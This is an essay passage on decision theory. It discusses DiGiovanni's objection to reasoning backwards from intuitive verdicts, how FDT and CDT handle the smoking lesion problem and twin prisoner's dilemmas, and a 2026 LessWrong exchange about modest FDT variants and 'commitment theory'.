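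DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to decision theorists starting from a verdict and looking for a theory that implies it. He compares them to a friend who feels strongly that he should play a complicated casino game and therefore assigns high probabilities to winning, when he should have used the probabilities to decide whether to play. A verdict is a claim that there are good reasons for an act, so the feeling that the verdict is correct can't be one of those reasons.

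DiGiovanni shares the common intuition that one should smoke, and he traces it to the idea that choosing isn't about managing the news. But he also wants to cooperate with a psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma, seemingly because his own cooperation guarantees the twin's, and that sounds like managing the news. FDT removes the conflict by identifying the decision-maker with an algorithm that both twins run. DiGiovanni asks whether he is an algorithm, since he seems to be a human being. If people accept that they are algorithms only because this lets them cooperate with twins and smoke, he thinks they have reasoned backwards.

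One reply is that strong intuitions may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni allows for this, but thinks such intuitions are weak evidence where people get little feedback on their reliability. Nobody has faced the smoking lesion problem and found out they chose wrongly.

His criticism applies more to FDT's picture of the agent than to the missing arrow. Before anyone invented FDT, people already had good reason to believe that tumours don't respond to future reasoning, and they would believe it even if they thought smoking was the wrong choice. Someone who left out the arrow would be reasoning backwards only if they did it to get the verdict.

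The dispute resumed on LessWrong in the summer of 2026. One critic argued that in almost every case FDT gives no advice until someone explains how one algorithm's output bears on another's, and used the lesion problem to test two possible explanations. In the first, an agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "smoke". She would expect to have the lesion, so she would refrain. In the second, she counts only what she would learn about other algorithms, which excludes the lesion. The critic then changed the case so that the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks who has it and makes those people both ill and more likely to smoke. The agent would again refrain, because her output would be evidence of what that algorithm had done.

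The critic is right that neither proposal works, but the second example isn't a problem for an agent who has a dependence graph. The checking algorithm responds to the lesion, not to her reasoning, so she treats its output as fixed and smokes. An algorithm's involvement matters only if its output would change with her decision. The critic's main objection is that nobody has said how she is supposed to know whether it would.

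A defender replied with a more modest version of the theory. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision-making, using ordinary tests such as comparing how the two respond to many inputs. If acting on such a match would leave her better off, she does so. Otherwise she follows CDT. She finds no plausible match between her reasoning and a lesion, so she smokes. This version needs no theory of counterpossibles, but it gives her no reason to smoke independent of CDT.

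*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), also from that summer, treats the contested advice as cooperation with one's past self. This view would also let the agent smoke, because her past self would have gained nothing by promising to refrain. She can work this out knowing only what an early promise would have caused.

The agent in the modest version also handles doubt differently. She considers only likely matches, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that something has predicted her choice wouldn't stop her from smoking. If she averaged over every graph she thought possible, an only slightly greater suspicion would be enough to stop her.
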